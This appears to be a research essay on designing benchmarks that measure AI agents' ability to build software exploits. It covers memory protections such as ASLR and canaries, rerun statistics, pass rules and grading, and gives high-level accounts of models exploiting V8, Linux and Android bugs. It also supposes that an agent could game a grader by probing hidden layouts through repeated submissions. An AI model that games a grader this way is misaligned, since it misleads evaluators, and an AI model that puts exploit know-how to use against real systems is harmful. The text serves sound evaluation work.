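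The share also varies by type of target, and not in the same way for each model. Mythos Preview repeated 45% of its V8 successes and 23% of those on ordinary programs. GPT-5.5 repeated only 11% of its V8 successes but 36% of its kernel successes. (These kernel results are from May 2026. By November, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, an automated pipeline had validated 948 privilege-escalation flaws in Linux.)

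The difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 is too large to be luck, but some of it could come from the tasks, because each model repeated the ones it had solved. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both solved 91 tasks, Mythos Preview alone solved another 56, and GPT-5.5 alone solved another 26. A fairer comparison would use only the 91 shared tasks, but Wang and colleagues don't report those results separately.

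They also don't report results with only one of the benchmark's switches on, so the drop on ordinary programs, for instance, combines the effects of ASLR, PIE and canaries. These results therefore can't show how much realism a benchmark loses by turning off ASLR alone, the only one of these changes that the repeatability argument supports.

Even with every protection on, the targets are simpler than the software people use. Many of the ordinary programs are fuzzing harnesses, which are small test programs that pass input to a library, and the V8 target is a standalone shell without the rest of Chrome. Mythos Preview's 45 successes are therefore not an estimate of how many of these bugs it could exploit in the real world.

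### GPT-5.4's V8 exploit

GPT-5.4's V8 exploit, which stopped working under protection, illustrates what can and can't be inferred from a success without protections. Google's fuzzing system reported the bug in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training data ended. The report included a five-line script that crashed only a debugging build and produced a harmless error message on the normal build.

GPT-5.4 built a difficult exploit from a bug that appeared to have no security impact. It worked out what really triggered the bug and used it to read memory beyond the end of an object, then extended this to reading any memory in the process. It then found the C library's address and redirected the program to the helper that reveals the flag.

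The exploit already contained an address leak, but it couldn't determine addresses reliably with ASLR on. The heap sandbox blocked the exploit's later use of a forged object, so turning off ASLR alone probably wouldn't have made it work. Wang and colleagues also credit Chrome's renderer sandbox with helping to stop the exploit, which is odd because it isn't one of the protections the benchmark turns on and off.

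This result could show a V8 developer that the bug is more serious than it looked. But it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 could use the bug to attack someone running Chrome, and none of the model's 15 V8 successes was repeated in the rerun with protections on.

### CyberBinGym's hardened programs

Wijayadi and colleagues reran Codex on the 20 tasks it had exploited, using hardened builds of the programs. ASLR was probably enabled in both runs, so the comparison mainly tests compiler protections such as canaries and PIE.

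| | Original programs | Hardened programs |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the target bug | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Captured the flag | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Average cost per task | $41.69 | $34.50 |
| Average time per task | 3.05 hours | 2.49 hours |
| Average model calls per task | 404 | 335 |

Codex used fewer calls on the hardened programs, and the average was far below the nominal limit of 1,000, so that limit probably didn't cause most of the failures. Codex may have stopped sooner when it found no way past the protections, or it may have tried less promising approaches.

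Both surviving exploits avoided the stack return addresses and library tables that the added protections guard. They corrupted other writable data and reused code already in the program. One exploit, against a JPEG decoder, also depended on memory addresses that the program printed in its diagnostic messages. A deployed version might not show those messages to an attacker, so the exploit's success against the added protections may depend partly on the test setup.

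Wijayadi and colleagues warn that the drop from 20 to two includes differences in how the agent searched and failures in service delivery, so it "does not isolate the effect of hardening alone". The first row of the table supports that warning, because Codex triggered the target bug in three fewer tasks even though the crash test uses separate sanitizer builds that the hardening didn't change. Hardening could have made the bugs harder to study, but the difference could also be ordinary variation between runs.

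The records of individual attempts are better evidence of what caused the failures. In the task where a canary stopped a stack overflow, Codex found neither a way around the canary nor a leak that revealed it. Each new connection also had a fresh canary, so Codex couldn't guess it one byte at a time. The canary clearly blocked that route, though this doesn't show what caused the other 17 failures.

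### How many successes would an unprotected rerun lose?

Both comparisons start with tasks the agent solved once, and some of those successes were lucky. A second attempt will therefore do worse on average, with or without protections.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks without protections and a 15% chance with them. It solves about 30 tasks in a first run without protections. If it then retries only those 30 with protections on, it solves about 15% of them, or four or five. A reader might conclude from this drop that protections stop 85% of exploits, when they actually cut the agent's success rate by 50%.

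Rerunning the same 30 tasks without protections as well corrects for this. The agent would solve about nine, and dividing 4.5 by nine gives the correct answer of one half. Let *p* be the chance of solving a task without protections and *cp* the chance with them. The expected share of the original successes that the agent repeats is *c*Σ*p*²/Σ*p* in a protected rerun and Σ*p*²/Σ*p* in an unprotected one, where the sums cover all the original tasks. Dividing the first share by the second gives *c*. If *c* differs between tasks, the result is an average weighted toward the easier ones.

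Neither group reports an unprotected control rerun. Wijayadi and colleagues ran a set of 20 tasks three times, which allows a rough estimate of how often a success repeats, although they don't calculate it. Codex had seven successes on five tasks, solving three once and two twice. Comparing each success with the two other runs of the same task gives 14 comparisons. The other run also succeeded in four of them, or 29%.

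If the same rate applied to the 20 tasks in the hardening test, Codex would have repeated only about six of its 20 exploits on the unchanged programs. Hardening would then account for a fall from about six to two, rather than from 20 to two.

This estimate depends on five tasks. If Codex had solved one of the three once-solved tasks a second time, the rate would be 37.5%, and Codex would repeat seven or eight of the 20. If it had solved one of the twice-solved tasks only once, the rate would be 17%, or about three of the 20. The 20 tasks it had already exploited may also be easier than those in the three-run set, which would make the true rate higher.

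The range matters because two successes out of 20 could be bad luck. Codex would solve two or fewer tasks about 5% of the time if each had a 29% chance of success on an unprotected rerun, and about a third of the time if that chance were 17%. The canary case shows that hardening had some effect, but the totals alone don't show how large it was.

ExploitGym probably has the same problem, to an unknown degree. Lee and Brumley report that Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs on the V8 bugs it fully exploited. If we pick one of the two successful runs, one of the remaining runs succeeded and the other failed, so the repeat rate is 50%. If that rate also held for ExploitGym, Mythos Preview would repeat about 79 of the 157 successes it had without protections. Its 45 successes with protections would then be 57% of 79 instead of 29% of 157. This is only an illustration, because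 the tasks, time limits and protections differ.

Luck could also explain part of the difference between models. If GPT-5.4 solved more of its tasks by a narrow margin than Mythos Preview did, it would fail more of them in any rerun. Its 5.6% would then partly reflect inconsistency rather than difficulty with protections.

A control rerun would cost little compared with the original experiments. GPT-5.5's 120 successful ExploitGym runs cost $22.99 each on average, so repeating them would cost about $2,800, or somewhat more if failed attempts took longer. Repeating Codex's 20 successful CyberBinGym runs would cost about $830. Without this control, a rerun with protections on shows that some exploits can get past them, but not what share the protections stop.

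### The address leak

A third study, *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, examines which step agents fail on when ASLR is on. Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama presented it as a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They tested two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.3, on 28 CTF challenges from 11 competitions held after the models' training data ended. Each agent had up to three one-hour attempts per challenge.

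When an agent failed, two experienced exploit developers read its logs separately and identified the last step it had completed. In the table, the first number in each pair is for Claude Code and the second is for Codex.

| Target | Challenges | Found the bug | Leaked an address | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, heap bugs | 7 | 6 / 6 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 2 |
| Ordinary programs, other bugs | 10 | 10 / 10 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 9 |
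| Kernel | 6 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| JavaScript engines | 3 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Virtual machine escapes | 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| All | 28 | 27 / 26 | 15 / 18 | 11 / 16 |

The agents found nearly every bug but often got stuck when they needed an address. Of the 29 failures across both agents, 23 ended without a completed leak, and in 19 of those the agent had already shown that it could trigger the bug. Once an agent had leaked an address, it usually solved the challenge. Claude Code solved 11 of 15 such challenges, and Codex solved 16 of 18.

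In one challenge, Codex gained control of a function pointer in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, before it had leaked anything. It could choose where the program would jump next but didn't know a valid address. The program crashed, and Codex had to redesign its exploit but ran out of time. With a fixed memory layout, it might have found a usable address in a debugger and continued.

Fujiwara and colleagues didn't run the challenges with ASLR off, so those 23 attempts might not all have succeeded without it. The failures were also concentrated in certain types of target. On ordinary programs with non-heap bugs, both agents leaked an address in nine of ten challenges. They did much worse on heap bugs, where triggering the flaw often damaged the program's records of which memory was free. Later operations then failed in ways the agent couldn't diagnose, and a fixed memory layout wouldn't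 repair that damage.

Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that ASLR and PIE remain effective barriers even when agents have more time. Their follow-up makes this conclusion less convincing. When they doubled the time limit on the unsolved challenges, Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 and Codex's rose from 16 to 23. Some of the improvement may have come from trying again, since they didn't also rerun the challenges with the original limit. In another test, they gave agents the logs of their own failed attempts at eight of the hardest challenges, and the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%.

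These results suggest that ASLR delayed the agents more often than it stopped them. This may be less true of real bugs than of CTF challenges, because a CTF author normally makes sure that a solution exists. If a real bug offers no way to leak an address, spending more time on it may not help.

### Is an unprotected score a useful upper bound?

One defence of scores measured without protections is that they are unlikely to understate a model's ability, since a model should do at least as well without protections as with them. A company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release may prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low. A model that fails almost every unprotected task is unlikely to do well on protected ones under the same conditions.

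Testing with protections off may also reveal a developing ability earlier. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest models from February could "only barely" develop exploits in simulations with most defences disabled. By May, the paper reports, Mythos Preview had built complete exploits for widely used software. A test that counted only full exploits against protected software might have shown no such ability in February.

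The GLM models from the Chinese lab Z.ai showed a similar pattern. GLM-5.1 solved four of 898 ExploitGym tasks with protections off and none with them on. In November 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that GLM 5.3 had built working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. It worked from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Only the unprotected score had given even a weak warning of this ability.

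However, a score with protections off is an upper bound only for the same tasks, with the same time, tools and number of attempts. ExploitGym gave each agent one two-hour attempt, while a real attacker can keep going for days, choose an easier bug or combine several. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are therefore not an upper bound on what an attacker could do with it. They also exclude 69 flags it captured through unintended bugs.

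The bound is also much looser for some models than for others. GPT-5.4's unprotected score is 18 times its protected score, while the ratio is about six for GPT-5.5 and 3.5 for Mythos Preview. A company that set one danger threshold on unprotected scores would unintentionally be far more cautious about some models than about others.

More seriously, an unprotected score can understate how quickly the danger is growing. Mythos Preview solved 31% more unprotected tasks than GPT-5.5, but more than twice as many protected ones. Between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, unprotected successes roughly tripled, while protected successes rose from three to 45. Someone watching only the unprotected scores would have missed the much larger gain against defended software. Rerun noise makes the exact ratios uncertain, but it would have to be very uneven to explain the whole difference.

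This supports Lee and Brumley's view that turning protections off changes the capability being measured. Comparing the two benchmarks, they treat ExploitGym's default V8 setting as roughly equal to the third tier of their own scale, where an agent controls some memory but is still inside the heap sandbox. That control can be enough to run code when the sandbox is off, but otherwise the agent still has to escape, which GPT-5.5 rarely managed in ExploitBench. Turning the sandbox off therefore removes a large part of the work.

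OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* likewise calls ExploitBench's task harder than ExploitGym's because it has more protections, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on ExploitBench. Differences in scoring can affect a headline score more than protections do, which is another reason to compare protected and unprotected results only within one benchmark.

Partial credit on a protected target can also give early warning, since it can show progress before a model has a complete exploit. It also shows how much the model still has to do to get past the defenses. Such a test takes more work to build, so an unprotected target is still a reasonable, simple screen for weaker models. Once a model passes that screen, its unprotected score is a poor basis for deciding how dangerous the model is.

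A company can respond cautiously to a test result without making the test less realistic. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Chromium and Firefox as part of judging whether the model had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The model found bugs and built parts of exploits, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the threshold, but still strengthened the safeguards and released it in phases, partly because a benchmark can't capture every way someone might use a model.

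## How many trials does a protected target need, and what should count as a pass?

When a benchmark keeps protections on, the same exploit can work on one run and fail on the next, so the designers have to decide how to grade it. They can replay the exploit several times and apply a pass rule, but the right number of replays depends on what they want to measure. A single success shows that the exploit can work. Telling an exploit that works 90% of the time from one that works half the time takes about ten replays, and measuring reliability to within ten percentage points takes about a hundred.

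### Three pass rules

Each replay on a fresh copy of the target is a trial that succeeds with probability *p*, and we assume for now that the trials are independent. The chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* replays is C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* replays succeed. The table gives the chance of passing for an exploit that guesses four bits of an address (*p* = 1/16), one that works half the time and one that works 90% of the time.

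| Pass rule | *p* = 1/16 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replay | 6.25% | 50% | 90% |
| Any of three | 17.6% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| Three of three | 0.02% | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| At least eight of ten | 1 in 107 million | 5.5% | 93.0% |

The "any of three" rule suits tests of whether an exploit can work at all. A false pass is very unlikely, because an exploit can't produce a fresh random secret by luck. But the rule also misses real exploits. One that has to guess four random bits will fail all three trials more than 80% of the time, and a benchmark builder would need 47 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

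Requiring eight successes in ten trials is a suitable test of whether an exploit works dependably. It passes 93% of exploits that are 90% reliable and only about 5% of those that work half the time. ExploitBench requires three successes in three trials, which takes fewer replays but does worse on both measures. That rule rejects more than a quarter of the 90% exploits and passes one in eight of the 50% ones.

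An "eight of ten" rule often takes fewer than ten replays, because the grader can stop at the third failure or the eighth success, when the remaining replays can't change the verdict. Most exploits that guess four bits would fail their first three replays, so grading them would take no more replays than under "three of three".

### Would a second grading agree?

If an exploit passes a rule with probability *q*, two independent gradings agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

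| Pass rule | *p* = 1/16 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replay | 88% | 50% | 82% |
| Any of three | 71% | 78% | 99.8% |
| Three of three | Nearly 100% | 78% | 60% |
| At least eight of ten | Nearly 100% | 90% | 87% |

Requiring more successful replays can make a verdict less repeatable. If an exploit works 90% of the time, two graders who each replay it once will agree 82% of the time, but if each requires three successes out of three, they will agree only 60% of the time. The stricter rule lowers the exploit's chance of passing from 90% to 73%, which is closer to 50%, where graders are most likely to disagree.

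Under every rule, an exploit at some level of reliability is equally likely to pass or fail. That level is about 21% for "any of three", 74% for "eight of ten" and 79% for "three of three". More replays narrow the range of reliabilities for which the verdict is largely chance. An exploit with 70% reliability passes "eight of ten" 38% of the time, but would pass "80 of 100" only about 2% of the time. An exploit with exactly 80% reliability would still pass "80 of 100" only slightly more than half the time.

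A benchmark can reduce this problem by publishing the count as well as the verdict. If one laboratory gets eight successes out of ten and another gets seven, their verdicts differ, but the counts show that the results are nearly the same.

### Estimating reliability from the count

An exploit that worked nine times out of ten may have a true reliability well above or below 90%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed success rate *p̂* in *n* replays, its limits are

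(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The more familiar formula, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), works badly for small samples and extreme results. It gives an upper limit of 109% for nine successes out of ten, and for no successes in 100 it gives an interval with no width at all.

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval for reliability |
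|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 44% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.7% |

Ten replays are enough for a reasonable pass rule but not for a precise estimate. Sammartino and Pasquini, whose HAVE system replays prepared exploits, used 100 replays where they expected results to vary. They chose that number to keep the margin of error within ten percentage points in the worst case, *p* = 0.5. That requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1², or about 96 replays.

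The last row of the table matters for judging a protected target. An exploit that fails 100 times in a row almost certainly isn't guessing four bits, because the chance of that many failures would be only 0.16%. But an exploit that guesses eight bits, and so works once in 256 runs on average, would fail all 100 replays about two-thirds of the time. An attacker who can retry thousands of times could still use it. A benchmark should therefore report "0 of 100" instead of "impossible".

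### When replays are not independent

These calculations assume that every replay draws a new memory layout. If the replays share a layout, the results can be badly misleading.

Suppose an exploit always guesses the same value for four random address bits, and the grader runs it ten times against a service that keeps the same memory layout. The guess is right in all ten trials or in none, so the exploit has a one in 16 chance of scoring ten out of ten and passing an "eight of ten" threshold. With a new random layout for each trial, its chance of passing would be one in 107 million. The Wilson interval for the perfect score would be 72% to 100%, although the exploit's reliability across all layouts is 6.25%.

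Replays can share a memory layout with forking servers, and on Windows and macOS if the machine doesn't reboot between replays. Replays from the same HAVE snapshot also share a layout, so 100 of them sample only one.

If a grader runs *R* replays on each of *L* layouts, and results on the same layout have a correlation of *ρ*, the replays are worth about *LR*/(1 + (*R* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With ten replays on each of ten layouts and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 replays are worth about 18. If the layout completely determines the result, they are worth ten. The grader learns more from one replay on each of 100 layouts.

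Restarting the whole target (rebooting, for a kernel) before each replay avoids the problem. Spreading the replays over time also helps, because ten replays on an overloaded server can all fail for the same reason.

### Aftershock's ten replays

Aftershock is the most complete example of this kind of grading so far. Shehada and Qian began with 10,301 Linux kernel vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2024 and September 2026 and filtered them down to 152 that appeared to affect Android. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered 38 of these from an ordinary app. The agent then tried to turn each of the 38 into a full exploit, with a spending limit of $1,250 per bug, and succeeded with 17.

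Shehada and Qian call their grader, whose machine the agent can't inspect, a "blind evaluator". It grades a submitted app in four steps:

1. The grader starts a separate virtual machine with the target's kernel and Android version.
2. It puts a new secret in a file that only the administrator can read.
3. It installs the app and launches it with ordinary rights.
4. It checks that the app gained administrator rights, stopped SELinux (Android's system of access rules) from blocking actions, and copied the secret to its own folder.

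The agent receives only the verdict and a short reason for any failure. No language model takes part in these steps. A separate model then checks whether each successful exploit used the intended bug, and it found that all 17 did.

The table adds Wilson intervals to the results of the ten replays of each exploit.

| Successes out of ten | Exploits | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 72% to 100% |
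| 9 | 5 | 60% to 98% |
| 8 | 3 | 49% to 94% |
| 3 | 1 | 11% to 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 2% to 40% |

The median reliability was 90%, and 15 of the 17 exploits reached at least 80%. Overall, 143 of the 170 replays (84%) succeeded. These results are good evidence that a grader can test exploits against a production kernel, despite its background activity, and get stable results for most of them.

The table includes improvements that the agent made after its first success. Twelve of the 17 exploits reached 80% without rework. Shehada and Qian had the agent rework the other five, for a total of $605.76, and three of them then reached 80%. A benchmark that allows this kind of rework should publish both the initial result (12 of 17 dependable) and the revised one (15 of 17), because they measure different abilities.

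Retesting only the weak exploits also makes the improvement look larger than it is. An exploit with a true reliability of 75% would fail the eight-of-ten threshold almost half the time, and could then pass a retest unchanged. Luck is unlikely to explain the exploit that went from four successes to ten, but it could account for some of a smaller gain.

Aftershock's high success rates show that exploits can cope with unpredictable timing and heap contents, but they are much weaker evidence about targets where an exploit has to discover a randomised address, as it usually must in a benchmark with ASLR on. Although Shehada and Qian list KASLR among the active defences, they also write that "KASLR is bypassed on Pixel and Cuttlefish", the phones and the virtual device they tested. One exploit made its first change to kernel memory at a fixed location, without an address leak.

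The tests on real phones show why a single success can't replace replays. The agent adapted exploits for nine of the bugs to Google's Pixel phones and passed in 12 of 14 combinations of bug, phone and Android version. An exploit that had worked only once in ten replays on the virtual machine passed on both a Pixel 9 and a Pixel 10, while one that had worked every time failed on the Pixel 9. The phone tests measured whether the agent could produce a working version for each phone, so a pass doesn't mean the exploit was reliable. Shehada and Qian tested only nine of the 17 bugs because an operator had to reinstall each phone's software by hand.

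### How human contests judge reliability

Contests for human exploit writers have dealt with the same problem for years, and they set different pass rules for different purposes.

When Google launched v8CTF, it required exploits to run in less than five minutes on average and succeed at least 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM*. Google (2023) said it also wanted to "experiment with new mitigation ideas" and see how they held up against real exploits. Turning the protections off would have defeated that purpose, so Google set a minimum success rate to deal with unreliable exploits.

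The kernelCTF rules separate a first success from reliability. A researcher first captures a flag from Google's live target, which proves that the exploit can work. An automated check later reruns the submitted exploit to measure its reliability. In one version of the rules, written when Linux 6.1 was the contest's current kernel, the basic reward was $21,337, and an exploit that worked in at least 90% of runs earned another $10,000.

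The same rules set a minimum success rate of 70% for a special target with experimental protections, one of which randomises how the kernel allocates memory. Without a minimum, an exploit that succeeded by luck could count as bypassing the randomisation.

The rules allow "a sane amount of re-runs" when checking for the 90% bonus. Re-runs are reasonable if the test machine has a fault, but they can also make the bonus easier to earn. If the check used ten runs and required nine successes, an exploit with 80% reliability would pass about 38% of the time. With three attempts at the check, it would pass at least once about 76% of the time. AI benchmark designers should decide before grading which faults justify a re-run.

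Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack current software for prize money, uses a version of "any of three". The Zero Day Initiative's rules for the May 2026 contest gave each contestant up to three ten-minute runs, and one success was enough. The exploit had to defeat the target's defences, including ASLR. The Zero Day Initiative kept the same limits for October 2026.

Those three runs aren't pure replays, because after a failed run contestants could use part of their time to fix the exploit. An exploit may also be able to retry within one run. If a try takes ten seconds and a failure does no lasting damage, 60 tries fit into ten minutes, and an exploit that guesses four bits would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. If a failed try crashes the whole machine, the exploit gets only one chance, since the rules don't allow reboots. A pass rule should therefore also specify what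 the exploit may restart.

The Pwn2Own rule suits an AI benchmark that tests whether an attack is possible, and Google's minimum rates suit one that tests whether the attack is reliable. Neither contest requires a fixed memory layout.

Low reliability can also reflect the exploit writer's skill more than the target. In 2022, *Playing for K(H)eaps* tested techniques for making Linux kernel exploits more stable. Combining a new technique with existing ones more than doubled reliability on average, and the resulting exploits were 68% more reliable than versions by human experts. One popular technique made some types of exploit less reliable when the writer misused it. An agent that succeeds in four of ten trials may therefore have found a workable attack but lack the skill to stabilise it.

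### Replays and agent attempts

Replaying an exploit, even a thousand times, measures how reliably the exploit works but doesn't show whether the agent would find it again. Testing that requires more attempts by the agent.

An agent's results can vary between attempts even when the target stays the same. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether an agent could trigger 100 Linux kernel bugs, given only the patch for each. The agent triggered just over half of them at first, and 64% after repeated runs. Triggering a bug is easier than exploiting it, so these figures don't carry over directly to exploitation.

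Aftershock accidentally includes one repeated trial. Shehada and Qian asked the agent to adapt each exploit to two other kernel versions, and for one bug both tasks turned out to use the same kernel. The agent succeeded both times, but one run cost $11.59 and the other $32.51.

Shehada and Qian's main results come from one attempt per bug. Researchers had already published exploits for ten of the 38 bugs, and the agent, which had no general internet access, exploited seven of those. The other three were also exploitable in some setting, but the agent used up its budget on each of them. Shehada and Qian acknowledge that another attempt might take a different approach and succeed. They replayed each finished exploit ten times, but those replays don't measure how often a new attempt would succeed.

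Replaying an exploit costs much less than having a model make a new attempt. In HAVE, restoring the snapshot for 100 replays took about ten seconds in total. Rebooting a phone-sized system takes longer, but it uses only computer time unless someone has to reinstall software on a real device. Aftershock's 38 attempts cost about $27,200 in model fees, or $715 each, and two more attempts at every bug would have cost about $54,000. Attempts in ExploitGym and CyberBinGym cost tens of dollars each, but those benchmarks have more tasks.

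More replays may not make up for missing attempts. Suppose half of an agent's attempts produce an exploit with 90% reliability and the other half produce nothing, for an average score of 45%. With *A* attempts and *R* replays of each exploit, the standard error of that average is √((0.2025 + 0.045/*R*)/*A*). The 0.2025 comes from differences between attempts, so more replays can't reduce it. Going from one replay to ten cuts the error by about 9%, and going from ten to 100 cuts it by another 1%, while doubling the number of attempts cuts it by 29%.

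Benchmarks also differ in what they count as one attempt. Aftershock limits the money an agent can spend, and ExploitGym limits its time. ExploitBench limits the number of turns, where each turn is one round of model thinking plus one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley argue that a spending limit penalises models with expensive output, and that a time limit penalises models whose provider is slow that day. They note that under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models got roughly eight times as many turns as others. A turn limit can also be unfair, since one model may do much more in a turn than another.

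The software around the model also affects results. GPT-5.5 never ran its own code in ExploitBench's main experiment, but it did on one bug when Lee and Brumley ran it through OpenAI's command-line agent.

Researchers sometimes apply a pass rule to the agent's runs as well. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran an agent that looks for exploitable flaws in Python code five times on each program, and kept a suspected flaw only if at least three runs reported it. A majority vote makes sense for detection because any single report may be wrong. It would be a poor way to decide whether an agent can build an exploit, because a program has already checked each success. An agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts would pass a three-of-five vote only 16% of the time, although it would produce at least one working exploit in five attempts 83% of the time.

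### Reporting both levels

A benchmark with protections on should report how often the agent produces an exploit and how reliable each exploit is. For example, the agent could get ten attempts at a task, and the grader could replay each finished exploit ten times.

| Measurement | Example result |
|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working exploit | 3 of 10 |
| Successful replays of each exploit | 10 of 10, 9 of 10, 2 of 10 |
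| Attempts that produced a dependable exploit (eight of ten) | 2 of 10 |
| Average success rate across all ten attempts | 21% |

The first row is the best measure of whether the agent can do the task at all, and the third shows how often it produces a dependable exploit. The last row counts a failed attempt as zero, so it estimates the chance that a new attempt will produce an exploit that then works on a single run. A single combined score would hide the difference between an agent that rarely finds an exploit but makes it reliable and one that often finds exploits that seldom work.

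Graders need two more rules to make these numbers comparable everywhere. The agent should name one final exploit before the replays begin, so that it can't submit many versions and keep the luckiest. The run that first showed the exploit working shouldn't count as one of the ten, because the grader selected the exploit because it succeeded on that run.

Ten attempts at every task would be too expensive for all but a few benchmarks. A reasonable compromise is to run three attempts at each task and ten or more at a small random sample of tasks, then use the sample to estimate how much results vary. Replaying each exploit ten times would usually add little to the cost.

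### Hidden layouts and snapshots

A builder can draw a set of random layouts once, hide them from the agent, and grade every exploit on the whole set. This keeps the test conditions exactly the same every time without relying on one fixed layout.

Linux has no standard setting for recreating a particular random layout of a program. A practical alternative is to start the target 20 times in a virtual machine, saving a snapshot each time after the program has loaded. Each snapshot preserves its layout, which is a weakness in HAVE but useful here. Every model can then be tested on the same 20 layouts, so a difference between two models' scores can't come from one having easier addresses.

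The results would still vary for exploits that depend on timing, because a snapshot fixes only what happened before it was taken. A repeatable score can also be inaccurate. An exploit may work on the same 18 of the 20 layouts in every run, but the Wilson interval for its success rate across all possible layouts is still 70% to 97%.

The set of layouts also has to stay hidden. An agent that could submit unlimited exploits and see each score could try all 16 values of a four-bit guess and keep the best. With 20 random layouts, the best value would usually match three or four and score 15% to 20%, when its true reliability is 6.25%. The snapshots would also keep the same stack canaries, which an agent might discover over many submissions. A benchmark can prevent both problems by using one set of layouts while the agent works and another for the final score. It would have to replace the final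 set if the snapshots became public.

Snapshots can repeat a memory layout even when a builder wants a new one every time. If the grader restores a snapshot from just before the target starts, it may also restore the state of the kernel's random-number generator. The target could then receive the same addresses again unless the machine first mixes in fresh randomness. Checking the addresses after each start would catch this. For kernel targets, a full reboot, as in Aftershock, is simpler.

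### Banning hardcoded addresses

Another compromise is to turn ASLR off but forbid exploits from using addresses copied from an earlier run. The target would be easy to study and replay, and the agent would still have to work out the target's addresses on each run.

Enforcement is difficult. A program that searches the exploit for suspicious numbers can miss an address that the exploit calculates from several parts. It can also flag legitimate constants, such as the distance between two functions in the same library, or real addresses in a program built without PIE. Asking a language model to decide would bring back the variable verdicts that a fixed target was supposed to prevent.

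Replaying the exploit on a different layout enforces the same rule without anyone reading the code, because a copied address fails while a correctly calculated one still works. The 429 ExploitBench submissions with hardcoded addresses failed this way. Sean Heelan's 2026 Anamnesis experiments kept ASLR on in every scenario, so an exploit that relied on a copied random address would normally fail even without a written ban. A written ban is therefore most useful for telling the agent what the grader will test.

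The kernelCTF rules suggest a better compromise for benchmarks that want to leave out the address leak. They let a researcher submit an exploit that needs Google to supply the kernel's randomised base address, although such an exploit can't earn the stability bonus. An AI benchmark could likewise keep the layout random and give the exploit the current base address at the start of each replay. The exploit would have to adapt to a new layout every time, but it wouldn't fail just because the agent couldn't find a leak. Running a task with and without the supplied address would show how much of its difficulty comes from finding the leak.
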